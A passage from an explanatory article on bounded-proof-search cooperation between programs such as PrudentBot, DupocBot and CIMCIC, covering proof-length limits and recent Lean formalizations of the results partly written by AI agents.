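| P, with a larger second limit | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

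The theorem that Barasz and colleagues proved about PrudentBot therefore has a version for programs that halt, provided the two searches have suitable limits. Checking every text is a crude way to prove that a search fails, so K(k) may not need to be nearly as large as the argument assumes. If consistency proofs are short, a second limit slightly above k might be enough.

P still fails against some opponents with much larger limits. A proof that a DupocBot with limit n defects against DefectBot yields a proof of Con for a number slightly below n, and by the result of Friedman and Pudlák, that proof needs roughly n^ε symbols or more. Once n^ε is far above K(k), the DupocBot fails P's test and the two defect against each other.

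### Checking the proofs by computer

Proofs about program length are easy to get wrong, so researchers have started to verify them in Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which Duclaux and four of the same co-authors presented at a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, covers the 45 possible pairs of nine programs, including each program paired with itself. The researchers first proved each result by hand. They then built a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a theorem with a Lean-checked proof. Without help, the system reproved 40 of the 45 results.

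The November 2026 work by Duclaux and colleagues is much larger, at about 159,000 lines of Lean, and includes the proof system S with proof lengths. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean checks every proof, so a reader does not have to trust the agents, but does have to trust that the definitions express what the researchers intended. There are ten such definitions, on top of an existing library for mathematical logic.

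About 96,000 of the lines prove the polynomial bound on the work needed to verify a proof inside S. Critch had assumed that his proof system had a suitable bound, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* had assumed a linear one. The new proof needs no such assumption, so DupocBot's cooperation with its copy is now a theorem about S.

The main table of results covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs. Lean has verified the outcomes of 69 of them. For the other nine, it has verified how the outcome depends on whether certain proofs fit within k. Showing that they fit would settle the bounded consistency problem. All nine include DupocBot or CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

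Without limits on proof length, CIMCIC and FairBot are equivalent. The derivation used D3 with the same box throughout, which is not valid under a fixed limit. DupocBot defects against CupodBot at every k, but CIMCIC's move against CupodBot is one of the nine unsettled cases. If CIMCIC can prove within k symbols that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, then CIMCIC and CupodBot both cooperate, so CIMCIC's move differs from DupocBot's.
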